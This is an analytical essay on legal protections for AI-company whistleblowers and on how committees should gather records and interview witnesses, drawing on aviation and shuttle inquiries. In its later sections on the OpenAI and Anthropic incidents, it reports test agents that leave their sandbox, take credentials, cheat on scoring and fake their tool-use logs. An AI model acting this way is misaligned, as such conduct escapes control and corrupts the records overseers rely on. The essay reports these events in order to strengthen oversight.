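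US federal criminal law covers threats made before testimony more clearly than dismissal afterwards. A manager who threatens to fire an engineer to make her tell Congress that she doesn't remember a failed test could face up to 20 years in prison. If he makes no threat but fires her a week after the hearing, he would be harder to prosecute. The main federal statute on retaliation protects people who testify to Congress only against injury, property damage and threats of either. It protects a witness's livelihood only if she gave truthful information about a possible federal crime to a law enforcement officer, and senators don't count as law enforcement officers. Prosecutors could still argue that the company fired her to obstruct an ongoing inquiry, for instance by frightening her colleagues.

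### When a listing on the stock exchange matters

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, lets employees bring a civil claim for retaliation themselves instead of waiting for a prosecutor. It expressly protects information given to a member or committee of Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows certain kinds of fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. If she wins, she can get her job back with back pay. She must show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, but the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that she need not prove the employer meant to retaliate. If she shows that her disclosure contributed, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

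The Act mainly covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC. Google's parent company and Meta have had registered securities for years. In mid-November, TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that Anthropic's shares would probably start trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The Act protects a new company's staff as soon as its registration takes effect. OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety concerns, so its employees generally cannot use the Act.

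Sarbanes-Oxley can protect employees of listed companies who report fraud, but saying that a model is dangerous is not a report of fraud. Suppose a company tells investors that it monitors every test in real time, and an engineer knows that it switches the monitoring off at weekends. The Act could protect her testimony about this, because investors might have paid less for the shares if they had known. It probably would not protect a colleague who testifies that even perfect monitoring would not make the model safe, because that is an opinion about risk.

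### California and the bill in Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, as Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) describes. It also forbids them to punish some employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

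The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An evaluator would normally qualify, but a chip engineer who noticed the same risk might not. Protected employees can report to California's attorney general, to "a federal authority", or to managers and colleagues with the power to deal with the matter. Congress may count as a federal authority, but the law does not define the term, so an employee who reported to Congress might not be protected.

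An older California law is clearer about hearings. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects an employee who testifies before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", if she reasonably believes her information shows a breach of the law. The courts had protected truthful witnesses before that. In 1959 a California appeals court allowed Peter Petermann to sue his employer, the Teamsters union. He said that a union officer had told him to lie to a state legislative committee, and that the union dismissed him the day after he told the truth.

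Many whistleblower laws don't protect employees who report a danger that is still legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly close the gap. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no law is broken. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same protection as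 current staff. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If this Congress ends without passing it, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

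Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was reworking the safety bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. If Congress replaced SB 53 without enacting Grassley's bill, employees could lose California's protections before federal ones were in place.

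### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough.

OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news article claimed that Astra, its latest model, used a technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. The company suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety group. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal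 phones in September. Some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found more than the researchers acknowledged. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because they usually keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

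The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that they were not the source of the article, which had damaged their work on keeping models' reasoning visible. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to reporters.

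Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replies that the company gave her the access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

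An outsider cannot tell from this who is right. The messages that might settle the matter may no longer exist, and OpenAI has not published the policy it relies on or the findings of its investigation. Korbak points out that disappearing messages are a common security precaution in Silicon Valley, but they also make it harder for an honest employee to prove what she wrote. The dismissals might look suspicious because they came the day after METR's president testified to the Senate, but OpenAI had already examined the phones by then.

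The dispute is about contact with outside researchers, so the laws on testimony would probably not help the three. SB 53 does not list nonprofits such as METR or Redwood among the organizations to which an employee can report. It does cover warnings to managers, so Korbak could have a claim if he can show that his warnings concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, and a statement on X would not be enough.

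On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave Altman until 13 November to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

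The letter also shows why Congress needs such employees. Citing the New York Times, the members wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its August answer to Casar, so if the report is accurate, Congress learned of them from employees, through a newspaper, rather than from the company.

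Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear does not depend on OpenAI's real motive. An engineer who has seen three colleagues escorted out without knowing what they did wrong will probably hesitate to talk to a committee's staff.

The researchers' worry that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR has not come true so far. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that it fell short of Altman's September promise to give assessors the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This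 rule makes errors less likely, but an employee with embarrassing information cannot count on Apollo to publish it. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Clearer rules on what employees may share would help both sides. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. Employees who read that instruction know roughly what they may share. Korbak and his colleagues have asked OpenAI to specify this for its employees too.

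### Agreements not to criticise

A company can also discourage witnesses through the agreements that staff sign when they leave. A confidentiality agreement protects information, such as a training method, while a non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticising the company, even using public facts. A non-disparagement agreement is much harder to justify for a legislative witness, because a statement such as "I thought the tests were rushed" may reveal no secret.

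Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A spokeswoman said it had removed such terms from its departure process, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Most employees could not count on similar publicity, and few would risk that much money in the hope of getting it.

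Grassley argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive agreements discourage current and former employees from approaching Congress. This is plausible even if a court would never enforce the agreement, because a former employee may not know that and might have to pay a lawyer to find out. SB 53 addresses the problem more directly by forbidding developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

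### What former employees can and cannot tell a committee

Former employees do not need permission to testify and cannot be fired for it. Committees have relied on them heavily because they are easier to get as witnesses than current staff. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, since a model can be obsolete within a year.

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* dates his resignation to February 2024. Seven months later, he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers, himself included, could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. This evidence was valuable because it was firsthand and OpenAI was unlikely to volunteer it. The subcommittee would have needed a current employee to say whether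 the weakness still existed in September.

Saunders also warned the senators that OpenAI's o1 model showed steps towards helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI had released o1 days before the hearing and published its own test results, so on this point he was interpreting a public document. He was well qualified to do so, but his former job gave him no inside knowledge of those tests.

The two best-known former employees at the New York City Council's hearing in October 2026 had left their companies at very different times. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic only weeks before, so he could have described recent practice firsthand. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that he called for more transparency and slower development of the most advanced models. He could argue for that without recent inside knowledge, but the Council would have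 needed someone else to describe how OpenAI tested Astra.

People who resign in protest and then testify are not typical of their former colleagues. Some have strong convictions, a grievance, or both. Those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the company doing well. A committee can reduce the problem by asking a former employee when she last saw what she describes, and by putting her account to someone who still works there.

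Some current employees speak publicly. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition to slow the pace of AI development, Korbak and his co-authors report. These statements were opinions about the future of the whole industry. It is more dangerous for an employee to tell a committee, without colleagues to share the risk, that a named executive overruled a specific test.

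### David Kelly and the blame for other people's decisions

David Kelly was a British government expert on biological weapons and a former UN weapons inspector. In May 2003 he spoke privately to the BBC journalist Andrew Gilligan, who then reported that the government had exaggerated its published case about Iraq's weapons. The report caused a furious dispute between the government and the BBC. At the end of June Kelly told his manager at the Ministry of Defence about the conversation, though he did not believe he was Gilligan's main source.

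The ministry announced, without naming him, that an official had come forward, and its press officers confirmed Kelly's name to journalists who guessed it. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee then asked to question him. The ministry's most senior official advised against it, partly out of consideration for Kelly, who had come forward voluntarily and was not used to publicity. The defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, agreed on condition that members asked only about matters relevant to Gilligan's evidence.

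The hearing on 15 July was public and televised. Kelly spoke so quietly that the committee had the fans in the room turned off to hear him. One member, Andrew Mackinlay, told him that he was "chaff" thrown up to divert the committee, and asked whether he felt like a "fall guy". Mackinlay was criticising the government, but Kelly had to answer. Afterwards the committee wrote to the foreign secretary that Kelly was probably not the main source and that the government had treated him poorly. The next day he gave evidence in private to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

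Kelly died on 17 or 18 July. Lord Hutton, the judge the government appointed to investigate, concluded in January 2004 that Kelly had taken his own life and that none of those involved could have foreseen it. A psychiatrist, Keith Hawton, told the inquiry that the main factor was probably a severe loss of self-esteem, from Kelly's feeling that people had lost trust in him and his dismay at being exposed in the media. Hutton criticised the ministry for not telling Kelly that it would confirm his name, but did not blame the committee for the death. Many critics thought his report too lenient on the government, but the evidence he gathered does not support a simple claim that the hearing caused Kelly's death. Before the hearing, Kelly had already faced an internal investigation, the loss of his anonymity and a week of press attention.

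Privilege and employment law would not have helped Kelly much, because nobody sued him over his testimony and his ministry had already decided not to discipline him formally unless new facts emerged. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if her employer confirmed that she had run a disputed test and a committee then asked her on television whether she was a scapegoat. The members would need her account of the test, but they could hear it in private and put their questions about blame to the executive who approved the release. A private session would not guarantee her anonymity, since her name might already be on the system card, but it would keep her discomfort from being broadcast.

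## Interviews and documents before the hearing

MPs questioned David Kelly on television while basic facts were still in dispute, including whether he was Gilligan's main source. Accident investigators and public inquiries usually collect documents and take the engineers' accounts first, so they know roughly what each witness can say before the public hearing begins.

### How the NTSB investigates an accident

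The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees to handle roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and another 500 on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It cannot employ a specialist in every engine and braking system, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved and calls those organisations parties.

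The investigator in charge chooses the parties. After a plane crash, they might include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part. The board's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) limit party status to organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved and which can supply qualified technical people. Where practical, those people should not have been directly involved in the accident, and they may not hold legal positions or represent insurers or people claiming damages.

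The parties' engineers then work under the NTSB's direction. A manufacturer's engine specialist might help dismantle an engine, but the NTSB decides when and how to test it. Each party must promptly hand over what it obtains during the investigation. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator and share the findings. It may not release information about the investigation without permission. In 2024, after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists, so the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

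Investigators interview people who saw or did something relevant, and they usually record and transcribe the important interviews. A witness may bring one person, such as a lawyer, who may advise her but may not add to her testimony or argue for her employer. The investigator can remove anyone who tries. The board can also issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

Specialist groups then write reports on what they found, leaving out opinions about the cause, and the board publishes these with interview transcripts and other documents. It may also hold a public hearing, at which witnesses explain or dispute points in the factual record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of parties* bars lawyers from serving as a party's representative, even at the hearing.

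Parties to an NTSB investigation can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the draft report and the board's five members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). A manufacturer's engineer can therefore help establish that a bolt was missing, but cannot vote on whether the manufacturer's procedures caused the accident.

NTSB investigations are not meant to determine blame or liability, and a federal statute supports this by barring the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The NTSB interprets the statute as covering its conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports, so an engineer's account can still be used in court.

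Companies that help to find the facts are often potential defendants, which also creates a conflict of interest. The law firm Kreindler makes this criticism in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. Kreindler represents crash victims, so it has its own interest in the question, but the criticism is fair. The usual safeguard is to admit parties with opposing interests to the investigation. A pilots' union, for example, has a strong reason to notice if a manufacturer overlooks a fault in its own aircraft.

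### Statements, counsel and warning letters in Britain

A British minister can set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 when events have caused public concern. The chair, often a retired judge, can compel people to give evidence. Such an inquiry relies heavily on lawyers, unlike the NTSB, though the most important lawyer works for the inquiry itself.

The inquiry first sends a witness a written request listing the subjects she should cover. She replies with a signed statement and attaches relevant documents. Counsel to the inquiry, a barrister who has read the statements and documents, then questions her in public, sometimes for days. Lawyers for other people and companies generally need the chair's permission to ask questions.

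Before the report significantly criticises someone, the chair must send that person a warning letter describing the criticism and the evidence for it, and allow a reasonable time to reply. An engineer can then point out, for example, that she was on leave when the company made the decision, but large companies can also use the process to delay the report.

The inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but witnesses know that its findings can make liability seem obvious. At the inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block where 72 people died, witnesses from the companies that had refurbished the building threatened to rely on their right not to incriminate themselves. The attorney general then promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence against that witness.

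In 2020 the Grenfell inquiry questioned Jonathan Roper, a former junior product manager at the insulation maker Celotex. He said the company had added fire-resistant boards to the wall it built for a safety test and then left them out of its marketing. Roper called some of what he had gone along with "completely unethical". A legislative committee might have got the same admission, but it would have needed the test records and someone with the time to question him about them.

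### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a single sensor gave it false readings.

The House Transportation Committee began investigating within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Over 18 months it held five hearings, received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews, according to its report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

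In October 2019, the committee questioned Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, beside John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division. The chair, Peter DeFazio, displayed a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Questioning the two men together made it harder for Muilenburg to refer technical questions, or Hamilton management questions, to someone who was absent. But neither had approved the design of MCAS on the MAX programme.

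Committee staff privately interviewed Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX programme. He told them that he had not known until after the first crash that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that technical leaders well below him would have dealt with such details. The committee's report concluded that he had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

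The documents alone could not have established what Teal knew. The 2015 email showed that someone at Boeing had seen the danger, and a reader might reasonably have assumed that Teal, who approved the system, knew about it too. Staff needed his account to understand the emails, but because he had an interest in saying that he didn't know, they also needed the emails to check what he said.

Staff questioned Teal's superior, Keith Leverkuhn, separately on 19 May 2020. In the House Transportation Committee's *Interview of Keith Leverkuhn* (2020), he said he was responsible for the programme's schedule, finances and general management, while final approval of technical matters was typically left to the chief project engineer. Leverkuhn had therefore relied on Teal for technical decisions, and Teal had relied on people below him for the details. If the committee had heard only one of them, it would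 have been much harder to see where the knowledge was lost.

Staff for the Democratic majority and the Republican minority interviewed Leverkuhn by video in alternating hours. He was not under oath, but staff warned him that lying could still be a crime. They asked whom he had spoken to and what he had read to prepare, and he said he had spoken only to lawyers and had looked at two reports on the first crash. These answers help readers judge how much of what he said came from memory.

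Separate interviews also made contradictions easy to spot. When Leverkuhn said that Teal had received no bonus, the committee's lawyer replied, "That's not what he told us." Leverkuhn explained that Boeing used a formula based on personal and company performance and gave no separate bonuses. The two men may have disagreed only about the word "bonus", which shows why it is useful to ask a witness about an apparent contradiction before announcing it.

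Leverkuhn brought four lawyers. Three came from a firm that had said it represented Boeing, although he named one of them as his personal lawyer. That lawyer had also appeared for Boeing at Teal's interview (House Transportation Committee). The fourth worked for Boeing and sat in the room with him. Leverkuhn said he chose to have the company's counsel there, but an engineer who wanted to criticise Boeing might have spoken less freely in their presence. Under the NTSB's rules, he could have brought only one companion, who could not have argued for Boeing.

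The committee also interviewed Leverkuhn too late to use his answers at a hearing. It had held all five of its hearings by March 2020, when it published its preliminary findings (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Members had not yet learned that the engineer who approved MCAS did not know how it worked, so they could not ask Muilenburg why. The interviews still informed the final report and a law that tightened aircraft certification three months later.

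The report also harshly criticised the regulator, saying that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (quoted in Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). Democratic staff alone wrote the report, but Republican staff took part in the interviews and the committee published the transcripts, so a sceptical reader can check the report's judgements against them.

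### The engineers who advised against launching Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate.

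The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait. They did not want to fly with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the advice during a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the original advice.

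The commission learned of the dispute partly by luck. At a closed session on 10 February, a NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, gave an incomplete account of the call. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, was in the room. Without being asked, he told the commissioners that his company had first recommended against launching. The commission then asked NASA to keep people involved in the launch decision out of the agency's internal investigation.

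Two weeks later the commission questioned Thiokol's engineers and managers in public. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, described how he had argued against the launch and how the managers had stopped listening. He had also warned in a memo six months before the launch that a seal failure could cost lives, so the commissioners had written evidence of his concerns as well as his memory of the evening before the launch. They could compare what the engineers had advised with what the managers had sent to NASA.

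The most useful evidence on safety decisions came from Robert Lund, the head of engineering who had changed his mind. He told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove a rocket was ready to fly, but that night he felt the engineers had to prove it was not. Nobody had announced this change, yet it decided what the company would do when the data were inconclusive. When an AI developer's tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it faces the same choice between requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger.

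The data were inconclusive. One flight on a warm day had also damaged its O-rings, and the engineers could not say exactly at what temperature the seals would fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that managers and engineers alike had spent years accepting damage to the seals as normal, so the familiar story of reckless managers overruling honest engineers is too simple. I think she is right about the years before the launch, but the missing advice is no less important, because NASA's senior officials could not weigh an objection that nobody had passed on to them.

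The commission interviewed more than 160 people and reported in about four months. A House committee then held its own hearings, using the commission's evidence instead of repeating the investigation, and reached a somewhat different conclusion. It thought poor technical decisions over several years were a more basic problem than poor communication.

### OpenAI's reply to the August letter

The exchange between OpenAI and House Democrats in August and September 2026 lacked most of these steps. The members sent 23 questions before they had any of the records, and they had no power to interview the people who could answer.

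In its reply to House Democrats on 31 August, OpenAI said that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", that it would monitor its systems' actions more closely, and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. For the time being, shutdowns depended on security staff, who would pause the activity that triggered an alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

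To explain what had already happened, OpenAI referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by outside organisations, including METR and Redwood Research. Greg Casar replied on 2 September that this was insufficient and asked again for the logs. He listed nine unanswered questions, including how many times models had gained unauthorised internet access, how OpenAI had classified the models under its framework, and what had happened to the credentials and data they took (Office of Rep. Casar).

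Under the NTSB's party system, the agency controls the evidence and decides which company engineers may help it. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood was almost the reverse, because the company controlled the evidence and decided which investigators could see it. Casar complained that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first breached the company's internet boundary on 26 May and had used message boards since that month. Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that the investigators had received data on only one week. The two accounts may describe different kinds of access, but it is a bad sign when legislators cannot tell how much an outside investigation covered.

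The outside reports still showed that OpenAI's own security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company had let the tests continue both times. This was much more informative than anything known to be in the company's reply, and it suggests that even restricted access to records can be more useful than a carefully written letter.

Anthropic received a similar letter and also did not provide its logs when it replied. Casar said it had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026)). The company assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour in its three incidents. Casar (2026) objected that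 nobody outside Anthropic could test this claim without the logs. He was right, and even honest testimony from Anthropic's staff would not have solved the problem, because they would only have repeated the assurance.

### What the records could settle

A witness can forget when an alarm went off, or remember it in a way that suits her. Records made at the time are better evidence on such points, but each kind of record leaves some things that a person has to explain.

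| Record | What it could settle | What a witness still has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agents' actions | What the agents did and when they first left the test environment | Why nobody stopped them |
| The task prompt, scoring rules and permissions | What the test rewarded and which tools the agents had | Whether staff had foreseen that the agents might cheat |
| Monitoring alerts and responses | When an alert appeared, who opened it and when anyone acted | What that person thought the alert meant |
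| Capability reports and minutes | How the company classified the model, when and on what evidence | Disagreements that nobody wrote down |
| Internal messages | Who warned whom, and what reply they got | What was said aloud, and whether a remark was a joke |

For the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, a monitoring log could show the minute each one appeared, and messages could show who discussed it and whether anyone proposed stopping the test. If the engineer on duty wrote "probably a false positive", an interviewer would still need to ask her why she thought so. She might have seen twenty false alarms that week, which would make her decision easier to understand but raise more doubts about the company's monitoring.

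The members had already asked for the task prompt and the scoring incentives (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to Casar's reply, both outside reports described these but did not reproduce them. Even an accurate description may omit the sentence that led the agents to cheat.

The agents under investigation may have tampered with the logs of an AI incident, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked records of their tool use. Investigators should therefore compare a company's logs with records the agents could not reach, such as those kept by Hugging Face or an internet provider. Blumenthal also asked OpenAI whether technical changes in its Astra model would affect the company's records of agents' actions and reasoning. If more of a model's reasoning happens in a form people cannot read, future investigators will have less evidence, even if the company cooperates.

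Messages can mislead as well. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, saw the MCAS flight-control software behave unexpectedly in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The message looked like a confession when it became public in 2019, and prosecutors later charged him with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to the software, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A committee could seriously harm an employee by reading such a message aloud on television before interviewing them.

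OpenAI's logs might contain stolen credentials or instructions that a hacker could copy, but this does not explain why the company withheld the date on which it classified a model. OpenAI could refuse Casar's request for public release more easily than it could have refused a request for private inspection. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for assessing its models (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The agencies could keep dangerous details secret and would understand more of the logs than most legislators, but legislators would then depend on the agencies to tell them what they found.

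In his letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI to answer questions and provide documents on its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its account of the incident (Reuters). When a company redacts a document, the committee can at least ask for the specific passages removed.

### Two interviews at Nvidia

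In December 2026, House members investigating Nvidia used separate interviews to find out how its advanced chips had reached China and what its chief executive, Jensen Huang, knew about Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Four lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said they had asked both men almost all of the same questions. He told reporters that Huang had often replied that he didn't know or couldn't recall, whereas Teter "knew what the answers were" (CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*).

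By the lawmakers' account, Huang and Teter differed most seriously over Megaspeed. Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Yet Teter had decided to keep Megaspeed on an internal list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, said the two versions needed "reconciliation". He answered "Yes" when a reporter asked whether Teter had contradicted Huang, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*.

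Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked the chief executive for a job at Nvidia handling government relations in China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, found it incredible that Huang had not mentioned this the day before.

These contradictions are weaker than the headlines suggested. Huang may not have known something his lawyer knew, and he may have left out the job request because nobody asked about it. An outsider would need the transcripts to tell. The lawmakers also disagreed about Teter. Mast called him "beyond forthright", while Moolenaar said Teter's testimony had many of the same deficiencies as Huang's and that he could not give straight answers about export controls. Nvidia said Teter's testimony built upon Huang's.

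The comparison was still useful. If Huang alone had testified, members would have had to guess whether "I don't know" meant that Nvidia had no answer or only that he didn't. Teter's interview showed that someone at Nvidia could answer many of the questions, and members could then go back and ask Huang what Teter had told him about Megaspeed and when.

The House members could have questioned the witnesses in a better order. Investigators often start with the people who know the details and interview the senior decision-maker last, so they can show that person what the others said. The members questioned the chief executive first, so they discovered the differences after he had left. An overnight gap also gives a company time to tell the second witness what the first was asked. Huang testified again on 3 December, in public, but to the Senate Banking Committee (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang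 testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). The senators could use what House members had told reporters, but that is much less useful than a transcript.

At an AI developer, committee staff could first interview the evaluator who ran a test, then the person who interpreted the results, and finally the executive who approved the release. Each should answer the same few questions, such as what the test found, what it left uncertain and who recommended delay. If the evaluator says she asked for two more weeks and the executive says nobody did, the committee should ask about the discrepancy at the public hearing. A manager between them may never have passed the request on, as happened with the advice on *Challenger*.

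### Cost, delay and blame

This work takes staff and time that few committees have. The House took 18 months to investigate one aircraft, and the Grenfell inquiry took seven years and cost well over £150 million. The Rogers Commission was much faster, but it had a president's support, a single accident to explain and a space agency that could not plausibly refuse to cooperate.

A committee can reduce the delay by investigating one decision instead of a whole company. For the June alerts, it might need two days of monitoring logs, the related messages and three or four interviews. It should ask the company early to preserve these records, because a company may routinely delete messages or logs, and an engineer's memory of an ordinary working day will fade within weeks. Even this narrower investigation would be more work than sending 23 questions, and someone on the committee's staff would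 have to understand the logs.

Blame is harder to deal with, because a committee chair cannot honestly tell an engineer that the committee is not trying to establish who was at fault. The NTSB can say this, and its governing statute and rules give the engineer some reason to believe it. Casar and his colleagues asked in their first letter for an investigation into "OpenAI's culpability," including any negligence. They were entitled to, because voters expect legislators to hold companies responsible.

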